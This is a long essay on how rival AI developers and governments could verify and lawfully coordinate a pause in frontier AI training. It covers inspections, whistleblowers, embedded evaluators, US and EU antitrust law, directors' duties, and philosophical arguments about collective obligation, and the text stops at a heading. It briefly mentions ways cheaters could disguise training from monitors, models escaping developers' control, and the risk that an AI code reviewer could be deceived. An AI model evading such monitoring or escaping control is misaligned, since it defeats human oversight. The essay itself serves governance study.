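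To check the account, inspectors could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They could report only yes or no, but the code and weights would first have to be brought into the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify* compares the sensitivity of the code and weights to that of nuclear weapons' locations. Measuring a chip's power use from outside is far less intrusive, but a cheater could make training look like ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower.

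A more promising option seems to be slowing the connections between chips, so that a data centre can run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and slow only the links between groups. They could confirm this arrangement by checking the cables and using cameras, without seeing any code. However, slow connections may prevent honest users from using models for images and video.

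None of this helps with an undeclared site. To find one, inspectors would have to rely largely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

### People who know about a secret project

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. He cites an American programme that rewards people who report financial crime with 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

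If each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 87%. With 40 people, it is 33%, just above the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's example. A government can lower these odds by isolating and threatening its staff, and a tip does little good if the other country doesn't believe it in time.

Interviews reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question a site's staff. Scher suggests that an official from an AI researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the official's presence might also keep a frightened researcher quiet.

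As AI takes over research work, staff become less useful as witnesses. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project might then need chips but only a handful of people. In the example above, reducing the staff to five lowers the chance of a report to 5%.

### Whether anyone can check research

If the agreement also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, inspectors have to look for something even smaller than a training run. Scher cites an estimate that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world.

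But methods that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so anyone running a secret project will eventually want more chips to test them at scale. If inspectors monitor nearly all the large clusters, they can review the training code there for undeclared methods. They would miss the small experiments but could stop anyone from using the results at scale on those chips. Because this review would expose a developer's most valuable code, Scher would have an AI system read the code and report only suspected violations. Both sides would have to trust that system, and nobody has shown that it would resist deception.

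Some checks on known developers need no new technology. Employees from several divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way, although a determined cheat would find people to sign. Full-time inspectors are harder to deceive, and every American nuclear power plant has had them since 1978.

A ban might also deter research that inspectors would never find, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He also warns that governments could use this kind of monitoring for political repression. This risk is serious and grows with the number of researchers they monitor.

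### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in the outside evaluators they promised. The Los Angeles Times reported that Amodei's proposal would give these evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR began receiving such access in October.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* summarizes the terms of the access, citing TechCrunch. The researchers can use tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain material, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal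 was justified.

Other evaluators are less free to publish or have closer business ties to Anthropic. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

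OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

One of the four, Apollo Research, had already argued for deeper access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. Somebody inside a company can see a training run under way, months before anyone testing the finished model would learn about it.

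Embedded evaluators could therefore provide much of the assurance that a contract among American companies needs. If METR had the same access to all five frontier developers, it could tell each of them whether the other four had stopped. The companies would have to agree on how much METR could reveal, because Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could report only that a company had done no run above the limit that month, and a rival would learn very little else from that.

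Evaluators can't show whether a rival state is keeping an agreement. METR's six researchers can see what happens inside Anthropic, but not inside a military data centre in China or a secret American government project. China would also have little reason to trust a Californian non-profit that works inside AI companies at their invitation. For an agreement between the two countries, each would need inspectors it had chosen, with a right of entry that the host could not withdraw.

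### A trial between rivals

The dispute depends largely on numbers nobody has measured, and a trial inspection could measure some of them. Each government would open one data centre to the other's inspectors. On days it chose, the host would remove some chips or start a forbidden training run. Both sides would record how long the inspectors took to notice and what secrets they learned.

A harder trial would test the search for undeclared sites. A government could hide several clusters of different sizes on its own territory and ask the other country, or at first an ally, to find them. Suppose the searchers found half of the clusters within six months. At that rate, cheating that took a year would have a 75% chance of being detected, and the chance would be at least the 32% in Gan's example as long as the cheating took about 3.3 months or more. If the searchers found nothing in a year, or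 found only the largest clusters, sceptics would have good reason to say that nobody can enforce a low cap.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but in 1988 they still disagreed about how to verify compliance. That year, each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. They agreed on inspection terms in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

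A right to inspect may achieve little if governments are reluctant to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement could avoid this by setting the dates of its first few inspections in the text, so that no government has to accuse another to get one.

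## Whether competing companies may lawfully agree to slow down

American AI companies might not be legally free to sign the agreement, even if inspectors could detect every violation. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is what a joint pause requires. An illegal agreement would be unlikely to meet the safe-avenue-of-escape condition.

### Agreements that courts condemn outright

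Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody, courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also has competitive benefits, and the plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive way to achieve those benefits.

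Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their loss. Suppose a pause lasts six months, and a court finds that it made a chatbot subscription worth $2 less per month to each of 10 million people. Their loss is $120 million, so they could collect $360 million, from a single company if they chose. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, although that seems unlikely for a pause announced in public.

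*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court might treat a signed pause as an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If so, the court would not consider whether the AI was dangerous. Restricting research instead of sales would not help the companies much. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

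The companies' best hope would be to get the case heard under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead's earlier paper, notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar or when a product can't exist unless rivals cooperate. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Developers could make the respectable but untested argument that no court has considered an AI pause and that safe superintelligence can't exist without one.

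They would then have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objects that weighing lost competition against other social benefits is beyond the agencies' expertise and would lead to many more such excuses. The objection has some force, because the judge would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the companies themselves disagree about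 that.

### Why a credible pause resembles a cartel

Members of a cartel, like companies in a pause, each gain by cheating, so they need quotas, monitoring and penalties. A pause with these features will look like a cartel to a court, whatever its purpose.

Suppose five developers sign a contract to stop all large training runs if any one of their models fails a test. They may resume on 1 July if an arbitrator is satisfied, and any company that resumes early forfeits a $1 billion deposit. The trigger lets one company's failed test restrict what the other four produce. Because of the end date, each company knows when its rivals can start training again. The arbitrator takes the decision to resume away from the companies, and the deposit penalises a company for competing. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove that rivals made an agreement, but the signed contract would be direct evidence of one.

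Felstead applies this reasoning to the four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pauses carry little legal risk, and a pause required by law carries none. A contract among the developers carries the most. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failure would still halt another's work. Companies can therefore lower their legal risk by committing to less, but then their rivals have less reason to trust them.

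Verification has a similar problem. If METR told each of the five developers privately whether the other four had stopped, it would give competitors sensitive information about one another's plans. Publishing the findings would probably be safer.

### Acting alone in the hope that others follow

A company that pauses on its own does not violate section 1, because it has made no agreement. If its rivals notice and also pause, that is usually lawful too. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour is not enough to show a conspiracy. Companies could therefore imitate the informal nuclear test moratorium, provided that each decides for itself and remains free to resume.

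Conditional offers are riskier. In 2004 the advertising company Valassis told investors on a call that it would stop undercutting its main rival, but would resume the price war if the rival did not do the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if others do is also conditional, but it is much less likely to cause legal trouble because it named no rival or date and asked for government involvement. An offer that named a rival and a date would be more useful for starting a pause, but it would also look more like an invitation to collude.

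Private plaintiffs sued before there was any contract to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit filed nine days after Amodei's September essay. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show an agreement, and chief executives publicly praising one another's essays is weak evidence of one.

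### Routes through existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance risk paying only the actual loss, which in the example above is $120 million instead of $360 million. The Act would probably cover five developers designing safety tests together. But it would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict what members market or provide and most agreements that restrict their research outside the venture. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses with narrow safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent process that others can review.

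Companies can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to state its intention. If it says it does not intend to sue, that is only its present intention, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Still, requesting a letter looks like the most useful step available without action by Congress. Several of the Chamber's experts favour such letters, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who oversees the department's antitrust work, promising a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.

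General guidance would help less. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Those guidelines presumed some collaborations to be lawful, such as research ventures that faced at least three independent rivals, but a pause that included every frontier developer would leave no such rivals.

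Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the President to approve voluntary agreements for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The President could use it for a slowdown agreement without a new law, but would have to want a slowdown.

Competitors may also lobby together. Under a Supreme Court doctrine from the 1960s, jointly asking the government to act does not violate antitrust law, even if the companies want a law that reduces competition. The five developers could therefore publish a draft statute with a trigger, a release condition and an adjudicator, and ask Congress to pass it. But they could not agree to stop training until Congress passed it. In 1990 the Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., violated antitrust law by jointly refusing to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees.

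Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that stops because the law requires it to has not conspired with anyone. The same reasoning may protect Chinese companies that pause on Beijing's orders. American buyers won $147 million from Chinese vitamin C makers that had coordinated prices and exports, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2021, largely because Chinese law had required the coordination.

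But the leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would not impose a pause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and deals with risk transparency, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

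### Does anyone need an exemption?

Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, the Los Angeles Times reported. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

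These positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman is right that existing law lets a company improve its own safeguards, slow its own training and exchange warnings about dangerous flaws. Amodei also wants companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, which is the legally risky part. Altman's answer does not show that OpenAI could lawfully sign such an agreement.

Current and former antitrust enforcers have mostly opposed an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, since both could protect them from challengers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Kanter's argument is a good answer to a company that wants to fix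 its own model, but it doesn't help a careful company that expects a careless competitor to overtake it while it does so.

AI companies have nevertheless asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The proposal that has made progress in Congress is much narrower. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Their bill would protect a developer that warned its rivals that a model had escaped its control, but not an agreement to stop training in response.

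Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December, so the exemption was not yet law and might not appear in the final text. No agency appears to have granted a waiver either. An agency could only promise not to sue, because only Congress can create an exemption.

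### Europe

American permission would not settle the matter for companies that sell in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.)

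An agreement can qualify for an exception if it contributes to progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no more restrictions than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause with a narrow trigger might meet the third condition, but one that included every frontier developer would have difficulty meeting the fourth.

### What directors owe their shareholders

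A chief executive who says that shareholders would never allow a pause has a weaker excuse than one who cites antitrust law. Directors of an ordinary company must serve the interests of the company and its shareholders, but American courts rarely overrule an informed decision that directors made in good faith. A board could defend a pause as a way to avoid lawsuits, accidents and lost customers. Its defense would be weaker if it said that the pause would permanently harm shareholders but was good for humanity. In 2024 a Delaware court rejected a claim that Meta's directors had to consider harm to shareholders' other investments, so Meta's board would have to justify a pause by its benefits to Meta.

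Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public-benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit stated in its charter. This duty makes a costly pause easier to defend but does not require one. Members of the public can't sue if directors get the balance wrong. In a listed company such as Anthropic, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over it. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

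Public-benefit status doesn't overcome the antitrust problem. Directors breach their duty if they knowingly make a company break the law, even for a good cause, so a board that believes a pause contract is illegal can't approve it.

### Which devices the law obstructs

| Device | Does antitrust law obstruct it? |
|---|---|
| Treaty, or a pause or waiting period imposed by statute | No |
| Compute caps and chip licences that governments impose | No |
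| One company's own if-then commitment or delay | No, if it decides alone |
| Coordinated pausing through a shared auditor | Probably, though companies could contest it |
| Assurance contract among companies | Yes |
| Walkout by researchers | Probably not, if employers stay out of it |

The walkout carries less antitrust risk than the contract because American law largely exempts workers who act together. The exemption is most secure when workers act over their own working conditions, and they can lose it by combining with employers. A chief executive who quietly encouraged the walkout could therefore put the researchers' exemption at risk.

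Antitrust law removes much of the assurance contract's speed advantage, because a cautious company would first want at least a favourable letter from the Justice Department, and preferably a statute. Companies could still write the contract now and make government clearance a condition for it to take effect, as merging companies routinely do. Nobody has tried this with a pause, so the companies' lawyers would want to show the Justice Department the draft before anyone signed.

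## Whether a workable design makes a coordinated escape reasonably available

Even a contract with the Justice Department's approval gets nobody out of the race until developers sign it, and nobody seems to have offered them one. The designs might therefore seem to have little bearing on the excuse that competition leaves developers no choice. But a critic of the companies could argue that the designs have already destroyed that excuse:

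1. Competition excuses a developer for racing only if it has no reasonable way out of the race.
2. There is a device that would bind a developer to pause only once it had bound enough of the developer's rivals.
3. If there is such a device, developers have a reasonable way out.
4. Therefore developers have a reasonable way out, and competition does not excuse them for racing.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Premise 1 adapts the criminal law's rule on duress and necessity, and it applies only to excuses. If Amodei is right that a careful company near the front makes its rivals more careful, staying in the race may need no excuse, in which case the argument doesn't apply to him.

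The phrase "there is a device" is ambiguous, and the critic needs premises 2 and 3 to be true on the same reading of it. It could mean that somebody has worked out how such a device would function. Premise 2 is then true, at least for developers that a court can reach, because a contract requiring every rival's signature would do what the premise describes. But premise 3 is then doubtful, since a person can know how an exit would work without having one. If the phrase means that developers could use the device today, premise 3 is much more plausible, but premise 2 is false.

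### When every developer blames the others

The political philosopher Robert Goodin partly supports the critic in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). He asks whether people who all ought to take part in a joint venture can excuse themselves by pointing out that the others are unwilling. Goodin argues that not wanting to do what one ought to do is no excuse, and that other people's unwillingness can excuse only those who were genuinely willing to take part if the others did. If everyone is unwilling, nobody meets that condition, so their refusals do not excuse one another.

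Suppose developer A would pause if B did, but B would race whatever A did. A then has an excuse for racing, but B doesn't. If each would race whatever the other did, neither has an excuse, even though each can truthfully say that if it had paused, it would have been the only one. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma are in this second situation unless a penalty changes what they would choose.

Under Goodin's condition, a developer that is unwilling to stop alone can still have the excuse, provided that it would stop if the others did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Even if he is right, every developer could still have the excuse.

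In the assurance game, A and B may both be willing to pause and still race, because neither is sure the other will pause. The philosopher Frank Hindriks describes Goodin's remedy in *When to Start Saving the Planet?* (2023). Each party makes two promises, "I will if you will" and "I will if (you will if I will)". All parties become obligated at the same time, once every one of them has made both promises.

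With only the first promise, A and B wait for each other, which is the weakness of the companies' public statements. Under the second promise, A must pause once B has promised to pause if A does. B meets that condition by saying "I will if you will", and A's pause then triggers B's promise.

Read purely as logic, the second promise commits A to pause whatever B does. If A doesn't pause, "B pauses if A pauses" counts as true because its condition is never met, and A's promise then requires A to pause. A lawyer could avoid this by making A's promise depend on a commitment that B has signed. An assurance contract that takes effect only when every party has signed does this in a single document.

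Such an exchange could be quick. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. But none of them made the second promise, and none of their statements referred to terms another company had signed.

Goodin's argument works only if everybody ought to join the venture. Zuckerberg, who sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown, would deny that they should. He may be wrong, but he isn't using his rivals' unwillingness as an excuse, so Goodin's argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

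### How good the prospects have to be

Individuals may have a duty to start the exchange. Stephanie Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Hindriks (2019) similarly argues in *The Duty to Join Forces* that people who can prevent a harm only by acting together should approach others, convince them to contribute and then act with them.

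In his later paper, Hindriks finds Collins's attempt to base such duties on Goodin's promises circular. If the duty exists only once people have exchanged promises, it can't require them to make those promises. Goodin's further claim that a person with a conditional obligation must also bring about the condition could break the circle. This seems wrong as a general rule, since a driver who must pay a fine if he speeds has no duty to speed. The claim is more plausible when the obligation serves a goal that everyone involved ought to pursue. If preventing a loss of control over AI is such a goal, a developer that ought to pause if its rivals do can't just wait to see whether they will.

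Hindriks's main objection is that if nobody has to cut emissions until enough others are ready, the duty may come too late or never, because persuading enough people can take years. He is writing about climate change, but the same would be true of an AI pause if no developer had to join until all its rivals had promised to.

He therefore replaces success with the prospect of success. People have a duty to act if four conditions hold:

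- Their action raises the chance of preventing the harm by enough to matter.
- The resulting chance is high enough.
- They have adequate reason to believe both of these things.
- Nothing else excuses or justifies their not acting.

How likely success must be depends on the size of the harm and the burden of acting. In one of his examples, parents who have lost a teddy bear in a shopping mall may stop looking once they are unlikely to find it. If they have lost their child, even a small chance of success is a reason to keep looking.

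This standard requires developers to do much more than they would if they could wait until success was certain. Suppose one developer's signature would raise the chance of a joint pause by two percentage points, and the pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. Signing then lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the signature saves 8 million lives on average. In return, the developer would have to pay some legal fees and perhaps get through a difficult board meeting.

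But the two percentage points are invented, and with so much at stake, a figure a thousand times smaller would still imply 8,000 lives saved on average. Almost any gesture could become a duty by this reasoning. Hindriks's third condition prevents that by requiring that a developer have adequate reason to believe its signature would help. The laboratory experiments with refund bonuses and conditional contributions give developers some reason to believe this, but not a strong one.

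Some philosophers set a stricter standard and hold people responsible only for harms they could prevent by themselves. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued along these lines that governments should fix global warming. AI companies say something similar when they ask governments to set the pace. Hindriks answers that governments may not control the outcome alone either, so the standard would excuse them as well. In AI, it would excuse the United States because it can't stop China, just as it would excuse OpenAI because it can't stop Google.

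Hindriks also doubts that conditional promises persuade anyone. He imagines a party guest who urges you to give up driving for fun, although you have just seen him arrive in an SUV. The guest says he will stop once enough others are willing to. His position is coherent, but you find someone else to talk to. Hindriks thinks people usually win others over better by acting first, though he supports this with examples rather than data. In one, someone runs towards a drowning swimmer in the hope that others will help to form a human chain.

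The events of 2026 partly support him. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model, Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. But when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic first responded that it had no need to pause.

A developer also has more to lose by acting first than a driver who gives up his SUV, because its rivals can overtake it. If it stops for a year, it may lose its place at the frontier and with it much of its influence over the others. Hindriks's argument therefore supports short early steps, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, more strongly than a long pause by one company. He doesn't consider a third possibility, a signed contract. It is more credible than the party guest's promise because the signer can't easily take it back,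 and it requires the signer to give up much less than stopping alone would.

### Unwilling or unable

A developer might reply that a joint pause isn't feasible, however sincere its own promises are. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith define a feasible state of affairs, roughly, as one that "we could actually bring about", so whether a joint pause is feasible depends on who "we" are.

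The five frontier developers could plainly pause for six weeks if they acted together. The Los Angeles Times noted that the leading companies could in theory slow their progress at any time, and OpenAI's 11-day halt shows that this is also true in practice. Philosophers often judge feasibility by how likely the people involved are to succeed if they try. All five developers would almost certainly succeed if they tried to stop for six weeks, but one developer trying to bring about a joint pause might have a 5% chance.

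The difficulty is mostly that other people are unwilling, and some philosophers would not count unwillingness as a limit on what the group can do. David Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) defends the view that justice might require things that people can't bring themselves to do. He argues that people who can't bring themselves to do something aren't necessarily unable to do it. The political theorist David Wiens has challenged this step. On Wiens's account, as Hindriks describes it, what is feasible depends on what is possible in the circumstances, which include people's skills, resources and history.

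Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example of scientific restraint is the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 1974, a group of American biologists had asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied, and at Asilomar they agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to continue. For commercial pressure, the article cites Boeing, which it says hid the limitations of its 737 Max because the company needed to catch up with Airbus.

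These cases help predict what AI companies will do, but they don't show what the companies can do. Few people would accept that Boeing was unable to tell the truth about its aircraft because Airbus was ahead. Likewise, a company that says its investors would never tolerate a pause is describing its own unwillingness, since the investors are part of the company. A researcher at the company has a better excuse, because he can't decide for the board.

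Estlund's distinction between being unwilling and being unable helps the critic less against a developer that really is willing to pause, because other parties' unwillingness is a real obstacle for that developer. Trump can't say that a treaty is impossible because he opposes it, since he could propose a limit to China tomorrow. But Anthropic can cite his opposition as an obstacle, since it has no power to sign a treaty in his place.

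### A design is not yet a way out

The objection to premise 3 is that developers can't use a coordinated escape that exists only as a design. The best evidence for this objection is the state of the devices.

In the table, a device is "described" if somebody has explained how it would work, and "drafted" if somebody has written terms that parties could adopt. It is "open for signature" if developers or states could bind themselves to it today, and "in operation" if somebody already has to comply with it. The grades and times are the author's judgement as of early December 2026.

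| Device | Grade | Who can start it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, including its compute cap | Drafted | The United States and China | Probably years, and up to 120 days more to register the chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Described | The United States and China | Probably years |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | Described (Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself) | Congress and the president | 2027 at the earliest, probably later |
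| If-then commitment by one company | In operation, with exceptions | Any developer | At once |
| OpenAI's limit on capability | Described | Any developer, for itself | Weeks, once it has chosen a score |
| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | Described | Developers and an auditor | Months, if the law allows it |
| Assurance contract among companies | Described | Any developer, or a foundation | Weeks to write, probably months to clear with the government |
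| Walkout pledge by researchers | Described | Any group of researchers | Weeks to launch, with no telling when enough would sign |
| Compute trigger | In operation in the European Union | Any government | Already running, but it doesn't stop training |
| Chip lock needing several signatures | Described | Governments and chipmakers | Years |

No binding device appears to be open for signature. People could sign the July letter, but it imposed no obligations. The devices in operation either bind one company, which can change its own policy, or impose duties that allow training to continue. Even if a developer and its rivals all wanted to stop today, no device in the table would make them stop together.

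Even a working institution may not provide a way out. *Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) gives the example of 1939, when several major powers denounced Germany's invasion of Czechoslovakia but the League of Nations was ineffectual at coordinating intervention. The League had existed since 1920 and its charter provided for joint action against aggressors, yet a small country that wanted to resist Germany still had no good way to do so. Aas thinks the other great powers clearly should have intervened, and they could hardly blame the League's weakness when their own reluctance was a large part of it.

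The short time available also supports the objection. If recursive self-improvement arrives in mid-2028, as Goldstein's estimate implies, developers and governments have about 18 months. That is too short for a treaty that takes as long as Kyoto did, and probably too short for chip locks. It also ends before a more willing president could take office. Private contracts and researchers' pledges could be ready sooner, but they have the weakest means of enforcement. Even with an early start, deterring cheating would remain a problem if, as in Gan's model, it becomes harder the longer a pause lasts.

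This is a good argument against waiting until the danger is plain, and the July letter's signers made it when they asked for the tools in advance. It is a less convincing excuse for developers that could have begun earlier. The frontier developers have had money and lawyers throughout 2026, and a contract requires far less of either than a data centre does.

A badly made device could also leave a careful developer worse off than no device at all. In both payoff tables in the first section, developer A gets 4 if everyone pauses, 2 if everyone races and 0 if it pauses while a rival races. Suppose five developers have all signed a contract that provides for no inspections. A does better on average than in an open race only if the chance that the other four all keep their word is above 50%. If each is independently 80% likely to do so, that chance is only 41%, and A averages 1.6, less than the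 2 it could get by refusing to sign. For signing to be the better choice, each of the four has to be more than about 84% likely to keep its word.

Inspections change this if the contract releases A when inspectors catch cheating. Suppose they have a 50% chance of catching it in time, and A then returns to racing and gets 2. At 80% reliability, A averages 2.2, so signing is better than refusing. The objection is strong against a contract that relies on trust, but moderate inspections and a right to leave largely answer it. In a contract among American companies, embedded evaluators could carry out the inspections.

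### The pause and the signature

The critic's argument conflates two things that a design might make available. One is a joint pause, which requires enough rivals to sign, a government to permit or impose it, inspectors with access to every signer, and someone with the authority to punish cheats and say when the pause ends. A developer can supply only its own share of this, so in December 2026 a joint pause is not reasonably available to any single developer, and the objection to premise 3 succeeds on that point.

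Committing to pause if the others do requires much less of a developer. It would need a text specifying the required signers and when the pause would start and end, its board's approval, and a trusted third party to hold the signatures until all the required developers had signed. Because of antitrust law, a cautious developer would also make the commitment conditional on government clearance, and would take the text to the Justice Department before showing it to rivals. One company could do all of this on its own, with very little sacrifice compared with a pause.

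A signature doesn't by itself get a developer out of the race, but it affects the developer's excuse much as a call for help would. A person in danger who calls the police and gets no answer can still plead that he had no choice. His plea would be weaker if he had never picked up the telephone beside him, even if nobody would have answered. This suggests replacing premise 3 with the claim that if a developer can bind itself conditionally without giving up much, its rivals' unwillingness excuses it only once it has done so or seriously tried. This fits Goodin's view, because a developer that won't commit even on condition that everyone else does has given others little reason to think it genuinely willing.

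Rivals' refusals would then be informative too. Hindriks describes a vault that opens only if two people each turn a key. Once one has turned his, the other alone decides whether it opens. If a contract requires five signatures and four developers have signed, the fifth is in the same position. If it refuses, even those who think people are responsible only for what they can control would have to hold it responsible for the contract not taking effect.

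A company could excuse its continued racing by signing a contract that binds it only if a rival it knows will refuse also signs. Giansiracusa's prediction that Musk would never agree shows how easily a company might find such a rival. The choice of required signers therefore matters as much as the signature. A developer that requires every serious competitor in the world to sign shows less willingness to pause than one that would accept the smallest group whose pause could do some good. A developer could also tell a trusted intermediary in private which smaller groups it would join. If it rejected all of them, the intermediary would know that the developer's signature was weak evidence of willingness to pause.

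The requirement would also have to allow for honest doubts about the terms. A company could reasonably refuse a contract that had no inspections or that could end only with a rival's consent. It would keep its excuse by proposing better terms, since the others could then accept or reject them.

By this standard, Anthropic has come closest, with its June text and its later decision to delay a training run without waiting for anyone else. But the text named no rivals and no starting date. None of the five frontier developers appears to have published terms that another could sign, so none can yet say that its rivals have rejected its offer.

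## What may be demanded of developers

A developer can take several steps before any rival has agreed to pause, such as publishing terms that a rival could sign. These steps are a small burden compared with a long pause, so critics can reasonably demand most of them now. It is less clear who has a duty to take them, because no single company can bring about a joint pause, and the five frontier developers have no common body that could order one.

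### Whose duty it is

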